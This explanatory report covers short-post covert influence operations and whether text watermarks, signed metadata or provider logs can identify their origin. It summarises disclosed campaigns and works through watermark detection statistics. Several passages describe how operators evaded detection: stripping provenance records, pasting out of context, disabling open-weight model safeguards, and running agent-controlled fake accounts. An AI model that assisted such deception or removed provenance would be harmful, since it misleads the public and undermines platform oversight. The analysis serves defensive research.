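# Content provenance and influence operations made of short posts

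## What a short-post influence operation is, and what provenance could tell us about it

An influence operation is an organised attempt to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) uses nearly the same definition: deceptive attempts to manipulate opinion or politics "without revealing the true identity or intentions of the actors behind them". A party, embassy or company that campaigns under its own name is not running an influence operation, however hard it pushes its case. An operation also need not aim to change minds. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) describes Russia's operations as trying mostly to change what people talk about, and many one-line comments can do that without containing an argument.

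Many covert influence operations consist largely of short posts, which here means posts, comments or replies of up to 280 characters, the length of a tweet. Language models can write these in bulk, and one response has been to demand content provenance, which is evidence about where a piece of content came from. The content may carry this evidence itself, or its maker may attach it or keep it on file. Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of text generators to mark their output so that a machine can recognise it.

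### Coordinated inauthentic behaviour

Social networks police influence operations mainly through rules about accounts. One example is the *Inauthentic Behavior* policy of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. It prohibits deception by a network of accounts, pages or groups controlled by the same people, when the goal is to mislead Meta or its users or to evade enforcement. Coordinated inauthentic behaviour is a more serious form, in which false identities are central to the operation and the operators use adversarial methods to avoid detection or appear genuine. Meta calls this foreign interference when the operators are in a different country from their audience.

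Coordinated inauthentic behaviour means accounts acting together while misleading others about who they are or what they are doing. Meta's rule on it applies whatever the accounts post about. An earlier wording also required that the operators "primarily seek to manipulate public debate", but Meta has since dropped that condition, so a ring of fake customers could now fall under the same definition as a ring of fake voters. The concept overlaps with influence operations but is not the same, since one person with one false persona can run an influence operation without coordinating with anyone.

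### The parts of a comment campaign

A contractor may run an influence operation's accounts. OpenAI linked the comments in *Operation "High Five"* (2025) to a commercial marketing company in the Philippines. In *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), it described one group of operators as probably a social media team at a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients.

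The operators work through false personas. In the second case, they posed as immigrants, workers, students, mothers, clerks and investors living in the United States. They asked ChatGPT to edit one of their work reports, which recommended giving each persona a believable daily life, keeping backup accounts, and separating the accounts' activity so that the platform would not notice the coordination.

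Operators then ask the model for comments in batches. Some operators in the June 2026 report requested a fixed number at a time, with a short character limit and a colloquial tone. The Philippine operators first had the model read posts about political events and suggest themes for replies, then had it write comments on each theme, typically of up to ten words. They posted these under videos on their own TikTok channels and, on Facebook, under news reports by mainstream outlets that had nothing to do with the campaign.

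A comment looks more convincing when other accounts respond to it. In *Operation “Sneer Review”* (2025), OpenAI describes a "main" account, often apparently created for a single post, that posted the first comment, and other accounts in the network then replied. Likes and reposts have a similar effect. In *Operation “Nine–emdash Line”* (2025), the only accounts that replied to or reposted the material often belonged to the same operators, one of whom attacked Hong Kong democracy activists from one account and then praised them in a reply from another. Neither comment would look odd by itself, because the deception was that one operation controlled both accounts.

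People still direct these operations. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, distinguish autonomous "swarms", in which many AI agents would coordinate and adapt by themselves, from AI-assisted writing and centrally managed networks of synthetic personas. They found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale.

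### How little text a short post holds

A language model writes in tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one and adds it to the input for the next step. In English a token averages about three quarters of a word. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the European Commission, includes a 75-word sample passage that counts as 100 tokens.

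Here is an invented comment of exactly 280 characters:

> I drive this road every morning and nobody asked us about the new toll. My mother lives on a pension and pays it twice every time she sees her doctor. The council found money for a fountain but not for people like her. Remember that when they knock on your door to ask for a vote.

The invented post has 56 words. Nearly all of them are common enough to be single tokens, so with the four full stops the post comes to about 60 tokens. Rare words, names and hashtags split into more pieces, which is why longer prose averages more tokens per word. The invented post uses the full length allowed, while a ten-word comment like the Philippine ones has perhaps a dozen tokens. The EU's code of practice on marking exempts text under 200 tokens from watermarking, and that threshold is more than three times the length of the invented post.

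### Three places to keep the evidence

Provenance evidence for text can sit in the wording, in a record attached to the text, or in the provider's own files.

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's word choices. In a widely used design, a secret key splits the vocabulary into "green" and "red" groups before each token, and the software makes the model more likely to choose green ones. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone with the key can detect it by counting the green tokens. In Puccetti's turtle example, 72 of the 100 tokens in the marked passage were green, against 51 of 91 in an unmarked one. The provider must add the pattern while the model is writing, because nobody can add it to a finished text. Users of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can therefore remove the watermarking step from the code. Researchers have tried building a pattern into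 the model's parameters instead. Puccetti judges that this is harder to remove but less effective, and that it needs longer texts for reliable detection.

Signed metadata is a record that accompanies a file and states, for example, which system made it. The standard Puccetti discusses for text comes from C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Its record includes a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the exact content, and a digital signature that only the holder of a private key can make. If even one comma changes, the hash no longer matches the content. Such a record is very hard to forge but easy to lose.

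Checking a post against provider records, or logs, requires only the post's words. The provider keeps a copy of what its model writes, and when someone submits a suspicious text, the provider searches those copies for text above a set similarity threshold. Only the provider can run this search, and it can search only its own model's output.

### Why a pasted comment keeps no metadata

A PDF or a web page can hold a signed provenance record alongside its visible text, but a comment box takes only characters. When someone copies a sentence from a chatbot and pastes it into a reply, the record is lost. Puccetti sees no practical way to use metadata on the short texts that chat interfaces produce, and according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026), the EU's code treats free-form text as unable to carry it.

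C2PA has tried to get round this. Unicode, the standard that gives computers a common set of characters, includes 256 invisible "variation selectors", meant for choosing between different forms of the character before them. A byte also has 256 possible values, so C2PA's specification turns each byte of the record into one of these selectors and places the resulting string in the text. According to a software library for the scheme, *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, the characters persist through copying and pasting. In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, a background note for the committee that maintains Unicode, Constable and Hadley (2026) object that the scheme breaks the standard's requirements for these characters, though they grant that it is unlikely to disturb searching or the display of text.

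A 300-byte provenance record, encoded at one character per byte, would have more characters than the visible text of a full-length post, and a network that counted them towards its limit would refuse the post. Removing the record also takes little skill. Puccetti notes that a program can do it with a simple edit of the text string, and that running text recognition on an image of the text also works. Operators who are hiding where their comments come from have good reason to remove the records and most honest users don't, so the surviving records would mostly point to honest users.

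### Detectors that work from style

A machine-text detector is a classifier that uses style alone, without a key, to predict whether a model wrote a text. It needs no cooperation from any provider, so in principle it can be used on the output of open-weight models too. But while a watermark or a log entry comes from something a particular provider did when its model wrote the text, a detector's score shows only that the text resembles other machine-written texts, and some people write like that unaided. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, reports that such forensic methods are not yet considered reliable enough under the code.

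A negative result is weak evidence under any of these methods. A post with no watermark and no match in a provider's log may have come from a person, another company's model, or an open-weight model running on the operator's own computer.

### Machine-written and deceptive are different things

Even if every machine-written comment on a social network came with proof of its origin, that proof would not show whether the account's claimed identity was false.

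| | Honest account | Deceptive account |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine-written post** | A nurse writes a comment in Tagalog, has a chatbot translate it into English and posts it under her own name | An operator has a chatbot write fifty comments and posts them as fifty residents of a country he has never visited |
| **Human-written post** | A commuter complains about a toll in her own words | A paid troll types comments all day while posing as a local parent |

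Provenance separates the rows, which differ in who or what wrote the post, while a platform's rule against deception concerns the columns, which differ in whether the poster is honest. Under Meta's policy, the paid troll breaks the rule if he is part of a network and the nurse does not, regardless of who or what wrote their posts. Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues (2026) divide the problem similarly in *Beyond Disinformation*. They examine whether a campaign's content shows care for evidence, whether its actors are authentic, whether those actors coordinate, and whether they disclose what they are doing. Knowing that a model wrote a sentence does not answer any of these questions. They classify automation under actors, because a bot that passes for a person misleads people about who is talking to them. They also distinguish anonymity from pretence. A dissident who hides her name from a repressive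 government belongs in the honest column as long as she does not pretend to be somebody else.

How much the mismatch matters depends on how many honest people use AI to write. In an invented example, a news report has 10,000 comments. An operation wrote 300 of them with a chatbot, and genuine users wrote the other 9,700, one in ten of them with a chatbot. A flawless watermark, readable in every post, would flag 1,270 comments, of which 970, or about three in four, would be honest. It would miss any comments that the operation had paid people to type. The European Commission's draft guidelines slightly reduce the number of honest comments flagged, since according to Garina ordinary editing such as grammar correction generally falls outside the marking duty, but they don't help detect comments typed by paid people.

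Real operations also span both rows. The Russian campaign that OpenAI described in August 2026 used ChatGPT to write social media posts promoting a supposed research institute, but 34 of the 36 articles that OpenAI sampled from the institute's website were copied from elsewhere on the internet. In the June 2026 case, some of the accounts that OpenAI connected to one Chinese operation appeared to have posted no text from its models. OpenAI connected them to the operation because they repeatedly reposted and interacted with accounts that had.

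Provenance can still be useful. The Russian investigation began with AI-generated posts and led to the institute, which suggests that knowing where a few comments came from can be a good lead even when it proves nothing about the accounts behind the rest. But someone must first establish where those comments came from, which may be hard when they hold 60 tokens or fewer. We therefore need to know whether provenance can identify posts this short, and whether other evidence, such as how accounts behave together and who runs them, can identify the deceptive accounts without also flagging the nurse and the commuter. The second question needs an answer even if provenance works, because a watermark cannot expose a troll who types his own comments.

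## What disclosed campaigns posted, and what effect they had

Most public evidence about machine-written influence operations comes from threat reports, which AI companies publish after banning accounts for misuse. A company can read what operators asked its model to write, and its investigators then look for the results on social networks. They learn things a platform would have to guess, such as what language operators work in and what they tell their managers. They know much less about who read the posts, because only the platforms have full viewing figures and operators can inflate the public ones.

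### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rate many of the operations they expose on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation's material spread beyond the accounts that first posted it. Ben Nimmo, an investigator who later joined OpenAI, devised the scale in 2020.

| Category | What the investigators found |
|---|---|
| 1 | Activity on one platform, with no sign of spread |
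| 2 | Activity on several platforms, with little sign that real people picked it up |
| 3 | Activity on several platforms, with some sign of real audiences |
| 4 | Mainstream media carried the material |
| 5 | Celebrities or other prominent people amplified it |
| 6 | It led to a policy response or other concrete action, or called for violence |

The wording for Categories 1 to 4 follows OpenAI's case studies, and the wording for 5 and 6 follows Nimmo's original scale. A higher category doesn't necessarily mean more readers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) places an operation linked to the Russian network Rybar at the top of Category 3, although Rybar's main Telegram channel had about 1.4 million subscribers. It places "Trolling Stone", a campaign defending an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina, at the low end of Category 4 because regional news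 sites had run some of the campaign's articles. The campaign's Facebook pages typically had a few hundred followers.

### Comments by the hundred

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) covers two campaigns that consisted mainly of comments. One, "Sneer Review", probably came from China. Its operators generated short comments in English and Chinese, with a few in Urdu, and many of these appeared on TikTok and X. One target was Mahrang Baloch, a Pakistani activist who had criticised Chinese investment in Balochistan. The network posted a TikTok video falsely accusing her of appearing in a pornographic film, and OpenAI saw the operators generate 220 comments about it. The video displayed 199 comments, so the operation had probably written most of them. The operators also wrote dozens of hostile comments about a Taiwanese game about resistance to the Chinese Communist Party,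 then generated a long article claiming that the game had met a widespread backlash.

Two of Sneer Review's TikTok videos collected 25,000 likes between them, and tweets from its main account typically got around 10,000 views. A video that the network also shared on Facebook had over 1,000 likes there but no comments and only 21 shares, which suggests that at least some of the likes were fake. OpenAI put the operation at the low end of Category 3, assuming the figures were genuine, and said it would lower the rating if they were not.

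Some of the accounts looked odd even to people who couldn't see ChatGPT's records. One with a Korean name commented in Urdu, and others with Thai and Hebrew names commented in English. OpenAI also had a performance review that the operators had drafted with ChatGPT. The accounts' behaviour closely matched its description of how the operators set up and maintained the network.

"High Five", the Philippine marketing company's campaign, posted at least thousands of very short comments praising President Marcos or attacking Vice-President Duterte, in English or in Taglish, a mixture of Tagalog and English. None of the comments that OpenAI found online had more than single-digit likes, replies or shares, and most had no engagement. The operators wrote in their prompts that they aimed to inundate comment sections, but their several hundred comments on one ABS-CBN News report were among some 23,000,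 or a few per cent at most. OpenAI rated the campaign Category 2.

Dozens of TikTok accounts posted these comments. They had published no videos, followed nobody and typically had ten followers or fewer. The Facebook accounts typically had no friends. A platform could see all this without knowing who had written the comments. The company had also used ChatGPT to write sales pitches in which it boasted of five TikTok channels promoting Marcos, and these pitches helped OpenAI's investigators find all five.

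The people behind "Trolling Stone" were more dispersed, using ChatGPT from Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay, and probably also from Argentina and Kazakhstan. Some wrote short news articles for Facebook pages that posed as Argentine news outlets, and others commented on the articles. They also attacked Rolling Stone Argentina, which had reported on the alleged cult leader, in comments under the magazine's posts about music. The Pakistani contractor had instructions to make each fake account post 20 times a day. Facebook's public page information listed managers in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan for the supposedly Argentine outlets, so anyone who checked it could have spotted the operation. Typical posts drew single-digit engagement.

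### Chinese operators and their choice of model

The two Chinese campaigns that OpenAI exposed in June 2026 both tried to join American arguments about technology. In "Data Center Bandwagon", the operators used ChatGPT to write short English comments blaming data centres for higher electricity bills, and posted them on X with hashtags such as #capacityauction and links to genuine news stories. Many Americans sincerely make the same complaint, so neither the opinion nor the linked article would have looked suspicious. OpenAI found no meaningful spread beyond the operation's own activity and did not publish the number of accounts. The clues available to OpenAI were prompts in Simplified Chinese, VPN connections (which hide a user's location) and work reports that the operators had uploaded.

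"Tech and Tariffs" produced short comments and political cartoons about American trade policy. One user called the accounts he ran a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform. Most posts got little or no observable engagement, and OpenAI rated the campaign Category 1. On X, some of the campaign's accounts and other accounts spreading false stories about stolen ChatGPT data quoted the same tweet within a few hours of each other. All the accounts that quoted it were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers. X appears to have suspended them all independently of OpenAI, which suggests that the platform had enough evidence of its own.

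OpenAI has a stake in both cases, because one of these campaigns attacked the data centres its business depends on and the network around the other attacked the company by name. It acknowledged that the public was already concerned about energy prices, and its claim is that the people posting these comments were pretending to be Americans.

In February 2026 OpenAI described a ChatGPT user it linked to Chinese law enforcement. The user had asked for a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who became prime minister soon afterwards. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report mentioned a hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI's investigators searched for the hashtag and found small numbers of matching posts on X, the Japanese art site Pixiv and the blogging service Blogspot.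 None of the posts appeared to contain output from OpenAI's models.

In other reports, this user said that teams in the province had 300 operators and had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight language models. OpenAI could not confirm either claim. The user also recorded that the unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of those posts (under 0.3%) received over 300 shares or comments. The Takaichi posts did worse, with view counts in single digits on YouTube and a maximum of 108 for a meme on Pixiv. The user reported that the platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days.

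A watermark on ChatGPT's output would have marked this operator's internal documents but none of the posts. Investigators learned as much as they did because he used ChatGPT to improve the writing in his reports.

### A fake institute and seven fake journalists

Campaigns can also use short posts mainly to direct readers to something longer. In August 2026 OpenAI reported on the International Burke Institute, which had a website of largely copied research. Operators in Russia used ChatGPT to write posts promoting the site on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. Some appeared under the institute's name and others on accounts that looked like those of ordinary users. The operators also generated replies to genuine Substack writers, usually ending with a request to follow the institute. The social media posts typically got few views, although the operation's Telegram channels generally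 had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI rated the whole operation at the lower end of Category 3.

The operators had told ChatGPT to remove any linguistic sign that they were Russian. But ChatGPT did not write the website, where an article about Germany referred to the "Svetofor coalition" instead of the "traffic-light coalition". "Svetofor" means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages. Fortune (2026) also found that one author on the institute's list of experts did not know the site was using her name, and that others had died before the institute existed. The institute rejected the suggestion that it was not a legitimate think tank.

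OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two more cases in October. The Russian operation, "Dark Clark", used an invented person, Mia Clark, to run a research platform for Latin America called the Social Research Center. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that much of the center's published work seems to have been original research by local employees who did not know they were working for Russians. The operators used ChatGPT mainly for reports to a superior, but also for fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings.

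According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators of one campaign said they had posed as an education authority in Lima and emailed schools, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that referred to the nationalist Stepan Bandera. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. OpenAI rated the operation Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level. It also warned that the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so their reports are poor evidence of what they achieved.

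The Iranian case, "Bogus Bylines", allows a direct comparison between long and short text because the same operators used the same AI product for both. They used ChatGPT to refine articles on the conflict between the United States and Iran, and to draft emails offering them to editors under the names of seven invented journalists. Antoniuk reports that nearly 100 articles appeared in roughly a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators also generated batches of comments in English and Persian, which drew few likes, views or replies. OpenAI rated the articles Category 4 and the comments Category 2. An article that an editor accepts reaches the publication's existing readers, while a new account with no followers has to attract readers itself.

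OpenAI finds that, among the 30 covert operations it has exposed in two and a half years, those that place material in real media outlets tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts. Another example is "No Bell", a Russian operation in its February report, which had little success on social media but reached the low end of Category 4 by placing articles on African news sites. Many appeared under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly had a PhD from the University of Bergen. OpenAI's investigators searched the Norwegian research database and the university's library and found no trace of him. His photograph matched that of a Russian law student. An editor could have made the same searches, which would have been more useful than knowing whether a chatbot had worked on the text.

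### Networks for sale

In its March 2025 threat report, Anthropic described a commercial service that ran more than 100 personas for several clients and used Claude to decide when each should comment, like or share. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a larger one, in which an account linked to an Istanbul technology company used Claude to build a platform for manipulating Malaysian politics, with about 1,000 fake accounts on X. The software aged each account before using it so that it would look genuine, and regularly changed its internet address. A dashboard let the user choose how many artificial views a target should receive, and one request was for a million views in support of the prime minister. Anthropic rated the campaign Category 2. It could not verify the engagement figures, some in the millions, because they came from the operators' own tools.

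Much of what Claude produced for this platform was software. Claude also rewrote genuine news stories for a fake outlet and drafted dossiers of invented allegations. A text watermark might have identified the rewritten news, but it would not have shown that Claude had helped build the system controlling the accounts.

Anthropic also found a network of about 70 fake news sites and more than 250 commenting accounts on X, and connected it to a single Claude customer. Most of the accounts were created in June and July 2025, when the sites appeared, and many had AI-generated profile photos. On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another, which Anthropic treated as a sign of coordinated inauthentic behaviour.

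In Bangladesh, one person rotated through 29 Claude accounts to generate at least 1,500 headlines and 300 invented news stories supporting the Awami League, an opposition party. Other software turned the text into audio and video for Facebook, YouTube and TikTok. A watermark in the text would have been of little use to viewers, because the material reached them as speech and pictures. Anthropic found matching videos on several channels and rated the operation Category 3, but found no evidence of a wider audience.

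### Agents on openly available models

In all these cases, a provider exposed misuse of its own product. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026), a New York Times article, describes campaigns outside this kind of provider monitoring. According to US officials and security researchers, groups in Iran, China and Israel downloaded Chinese open models and used them to run agents, programs that operate software and complete tasks by themselves. Hundreds of agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false political posts. In most cases, the operators had switched off the safeguards that normally stop a model from doing this.

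The Times investigation suggests that operations have moved closer to the autonomous swarms that Schroeder and colleagues looked for, since the agents reportedly handled every stage from creating accounts to coordinating messages. But the reporters called the campaigns crude, and their main sources included anonymous officials.

The best-documented example is IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company. The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* relays the New York Times's findings that IntelEye used DeepSeek to run roughly 1,000 fake accounts, which posted content both for and against Benjamin Netanyahu before an Israeli election. The company's co-founder said it had bought 10,000 accounts and given AI agents control of them, though only about 1,000 worked. The agents left comments to increase engagement, but he said they had little success. He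 denied that this was an influence campaign and described it as defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards.

Platforms can find such accounts without help from the model's developer. In August 2026, Meta exposed an Iranian operation on Facebook and Instagram. Skai.gr's *Meta* (2026), a Greek news report, describes dozens of fake accounts that posed as American citizens and used AI to make political content and memes.

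### Does low engagement mean little effect?

Short posts in disclosed campaigns drew little engagement almost everywhere, and machine-written text doesn't seem to have changed that. In the Rybar-linked operation, the operators generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. One tweet received over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while another received 57 views on an account with 827 followers. OpenAI reasonably concluded that follower count probably mattered more than the use of AI.

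Likes and replies are a weak measure of whether a comment campaign has achieved its aim. Somebody might read twenty comments beneath a video, react to none of them and still leave with an idea of what most people think. In the Baloch case, the 199 comments together gave the appearance of a shocked public, so no single comment had to be popular. *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (2025) warns about this kind of invented consensus and about harassment, and counting reactions to individual posts would miss much of both effects.

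Harassment needs almost no audience because it only has to reach its target. One account in the Chinese law enforcement case posted nine replies to a single tweet by the dissident Li Ying, known as Teacher Li, though it isn't clear whether he read them. The operator claimed in reports that such campaigns had caused some dissidents to lose followers, post less or give up. OpenAI couldn't confirm this but thought readers should take the claims seriously.

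The argument for a cumulative effect has a weakness, though, because small exposures can only add up if the same people keep seeing them. The Chinese unit's 50,000 posts across 200 platforms average only about 250 per platform, and the High Five comments beneath the ABS-CBN report appeared among more than 20,000 others. Repetition seems more likely to matter when an operation fills a small thread, as Sneer Review did, or repeatedly targets the same person.

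None of these cases includes a measurement of people's opinions before and after the campaign. DiResta (2026) similarly argues in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that whether the campaigns influence public opinion remains an open question. To answer it, researchers would need platform data on who saw the comments and a comparison with similar people who didn't. The evidence so far supports the claim that most disclosed comment campaigns reached few people, but there is very little evidence of how they affected the people they did reach.

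### Which operations get caught

The disclosed cases are not a representative sample, because each provider sees only its own customers. Evidence about open models tends to come from other sources. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports that the Chinese company GoLaxy appeared to be using DeepSeek's reasoning model to create synthetic personas for operations in Hong Kong and Taiwan. The evidence came from internal documents leaked to researchers at Vanderbilt University. Threat reports therefore probably overrepresent influence operations that use models whose providers could mark the text.

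Providers are also more likely to catch careless operators. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests that could be innocent or abusive depending on their context, such as translating text or modifying code. An operator who asks only for translations, and never explains what they are for, gives the provider little evidence of abuse. Many of the operators in the disclosed cases uploaded work reports or wrote sales pitches describing what they were doing.

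The companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says it presents the most notable and novel activity it has found, not typical misuse. This could make operations look more elaborate than they usually are. The reports could also understate how much reach operations can achieve, because a ban can end an operation before it has built an audience. OpenAI thought it had intervened while Sneer Review was still in its early stages. An operation that stayed hidden for years and gained a large following might not appear in these reports.

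### Where a readable mark would have helped

The table below is based on the generous assumption that every provider that could mark its model's text did so, and that anyone could read the mark in a post of any length. The last column shows what a platform, an editor or an ordinary reader would have gained, since the provider already knew where the text came from.

| Case | Was the text short? | Could a provider have marked it? | What would a readable mark have added? |
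|---|---|---|---|
| Sneer Review | Mostly | Yes | A lot on the Baloch video, where most of the visible comments were probably machine-written |
| High Five | Yes, typically up to ten words | Yes | A way to pick out a few hundred comments among 23,000, though the empty accounts were already suspicious |
| Trolling Stone | Comments and short articles | Yes | A link between the articles and the comments praising them |
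| Chinese law enforcement operator | Mostly memes, tweets and replies, in the posts OpenAI found | Apparently not, if local models wrote them | Nothing on the posts, since ChatGPT had only polished internal reports |
| Data Center Bandwagon | Yes | Yes | A useful lead, but no proof that the writers were not Americans |
| Tech and Tariffs | Yes, with cartoons | Yes | A lead to some accounts, but not to those spreading the stolen-data story in other words |
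| International Burke Institute | Posts and replies | Yes | Something on the supposed ordinary users, little on posts under the institute's name and nothing on its copied articles |
| Dark Clark | No, mainly reports, documents and scripts | Yes, for the text from ChatGPT | A warning about the fake leaks, but nothing on the employees' own research |
| Bogus Bylines, comments | Posted in batches | Yes | A lead to accounts that few people were reading |
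| Bogus Bylines, articles | No | Yes | A reason for editors to ask questions, but no proof that the journalist was invented |
| Malaysian platform | News stories, dossiers and software | Yes, for the text from Claude | A clue to the fake news outlet, but not to who controlled the 1,000 accounts |
| Bangladeshi news operation | Headlines and stories | Yes | Little, because the audience received audio and video |
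| IntelEye and the other agent campaigns | Comments and posts | No, the operators controlled the models | Nothing |

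## Why a watermark is hard to read in a short post

The table above is based on a mark that anyone could read in a post of any length, but actual text watermarks need a fair amount of text. The mark is a slight bias across a long series of word choices, and a detector has to distinguish that bias from chance. A tweet-length post contains at most 50 to 70 choices, and in many posts the wording leaves the model little choice.

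### How a green list works

The green and red lists come from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* by Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023). At each step, a hash function turns the previous token and the secret key into a number that looks random. The software uses that number to shuffle the vocabulary and puts a fixed share of the tokens, γ (gamma), on the green list. It then adds a constant, δ (delta), to the model's score for every green token and draws the next token from the altered probabilities. The lists depend on the previous token, so "fountain" may be green after one word and red after another.

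If the model gives a green token and a red token a 50% chance each, a δ of 0.62 raises the green token's chance to only 65%.

The detector needs the key and the program that splits text into tokens, but neither the model nor the prompt. It rebuilds the green list at each position and counts the green tokens. Somebody who has never seen the key lands on green tokens by luck, at the rate γ. The test compares the count with that luck:

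z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens the detector scores, and g is the number of those that are green. Chance alone would produce γT green tokens on average, and the square root is the standard deviation of that count, a measure of how far it usually falls from the average. So z is the surplus of green tokens in standard deviations. The provider chooses a threshold in advance and treats any text with a higher z as marked.

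In an example from Kirchenbauer and colleagues, a passage contained 28 green tokens when about 9 would be expected by chance. A watermark that strong is detectable even in a short text, but it requires a large δ, which also pushes the model towards words that fit less well, so a company that sells its model's writing will want a weaker one.

### What 50 tokens can show

If half the vocabulary is green (γ = 0.5), an unmarked post of 50 tokens has 25 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. About 1.6% of unmarked posts have 33 or more green tokens, and 0.77% have 34 or more. A provider that accepts a false positive rate of 1% must therefore set the threshold at 34, where z is 2.55. A rate of one in 100,000 requires a threshold of 41.

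These are exact binomial probabilities, which also describe a series of coin tosses. The bell-curve approximation gives a 0.54% chance of reaching a z of 2.55, which understates the false positive rate in a text this short.

Now suppose that marking lifts the green share to 65%. The average marked post has 32.5 green tokens, which is below even the lower threshold. The detector catches about 39% of marked posts at a threshold of 34 and 0.7% at a threshold of 41. The same calculation for other lengths gives:

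| Tokens scored | Green tokens needed, 1% false positives | Marked posts caught | Green tokens needed, 1 in 100,000 | Marked posts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 11 | 4% | No threshold works | None |
| 50 | 34 | 39% | 41 | 0.7% |
| 200 | 117 | 98% | 131 | 47% |

The first row is a ten-word comment like those in the Philippine campaign. Even if all 12 of its tokens are green, the same result would occur by chance in one of every 4,096 unmarked comments, so no count of green tokens could meet a false positive rate of one in 100,000. *Keyrings and TextOrca* (2026), an article by the French AI company Mistral about its own watermark, gives the same calculation for coin tosses, where a fair coin matches a given run of 12 tosses with a probability of about 0.00024.

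To find the length at which a detector reaches a chosen detection rate, one can solve for T:

T ≈ ((a√(γ(1 − γ)) + b√(p(1 − p))) / (p − γ))²

In this formula, p is the green share in marked text, a is the z value for the false positive rate (2.33 for 1%, 4.26 for one in 100,000), and b is the z value for the detection rate (0.84 for 80%). If p is 65%, catching 80% of marked texts takes about 109 tokens at a false positive rate of 1% and about 285 at one in 100,000. The invented comment about the road toll has only about 60 tokens.

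The squared gap between p and γ matters more for short posts than anything else in the formula, because a watermark with half the gap needs about four times as much text.

### Tournament sampling in Gemini and Claude

A green list changes the model's probabilities. Newer schemes aim to be distortion-free, meaning each token keeps its original probability on average over all possible keys. These schemes use the key in place of the random draw that would normally pick the token.

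Google DeepMind published SynthID-Text in 2024, and Google uses it in Gemini. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) confirms that Claude's watermark is a version of it. In SynthID-Text, the model first calculates the probabilities for the next token as usual. The software draws several candidates from them, and the same token can come up more than once. The key and the last four tokens then determine each candidate's value for each round of a knockout tournament. In the simplest version, that value is 0 or 1. In each round, the software pairs the candidates, keeps the one with the higher value from each pair, and breaks ties at random. It then writes the winner of the tournament.

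Anthropic's example sentence begins "The weather today was cold and". Suppose the four draws for the next word are "grey", "overcast", "grey" and "windy", and that in the first round the key gives "grey" a 0 and the other two words a 1. "Overcast" beats the first "grey" and "windy" beats the second. In the second round the words get new values, 1 for "overcast" and 0 for "windy", so "overcast" wins, though "grey" might have won with another key.

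A detector with the key recalculates the values of the words in the text. "Overcast" has a 1 in both rounds. Words from a writer without the key have a 1 about half the time, so an average clearly above one half suggests a watermark. A working version uses many more rounds, but later rounds add less and less evidence because the remaining candidates are increasingly copies of the same word.

Each token's value depends on the four tokens before it. If an operator asks for twenty comments and pastes the seventh into a reply, the preceding tokens are missing, and the detector cannot reconstruct the values of the comment's first four tokens. Losing four tokens hardly matters in an essay, but it leaves a 12-token comment with only eight to score. In the green-list arithmetic, all eight would have to be green, and only about 3% of marked comments would be detected.

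### Predictable wording

Both schemes need a real choice between words. Anthropic gives the example of a sentence about Isaac Newton's most famous work, the *Principia*, where only "Mathematica" can follow. Every draw in the tournament is then the same word, which wins whatever its values are. A green list also has little effect when one word is nearly certain. If a red token has a probability of 99%, a δ of 0.62 lowers it only to 98%.

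Entropy measures how much choice the model has. It is the sum of −p log₂ p over all possible tokens, where p is each token's probability, and is measured in bits. Two equally likely words have an entropy of 1 bit, a 90–10 split has 0.47 bits and a 99–1 split has 0.08. The watermark signal shrinks as entropy falls. When two different words meet in the tournament, at least one of them has a 1 three times in four, while two copies of the same word have a 1 only half the time. In the first round, the winner therefore has a 1 in 62.5% of cases if the model is evenly split between two words, in 54.5% if the split is 90–10, and in 50%, the same as in unmarked text, if only one word is possible.

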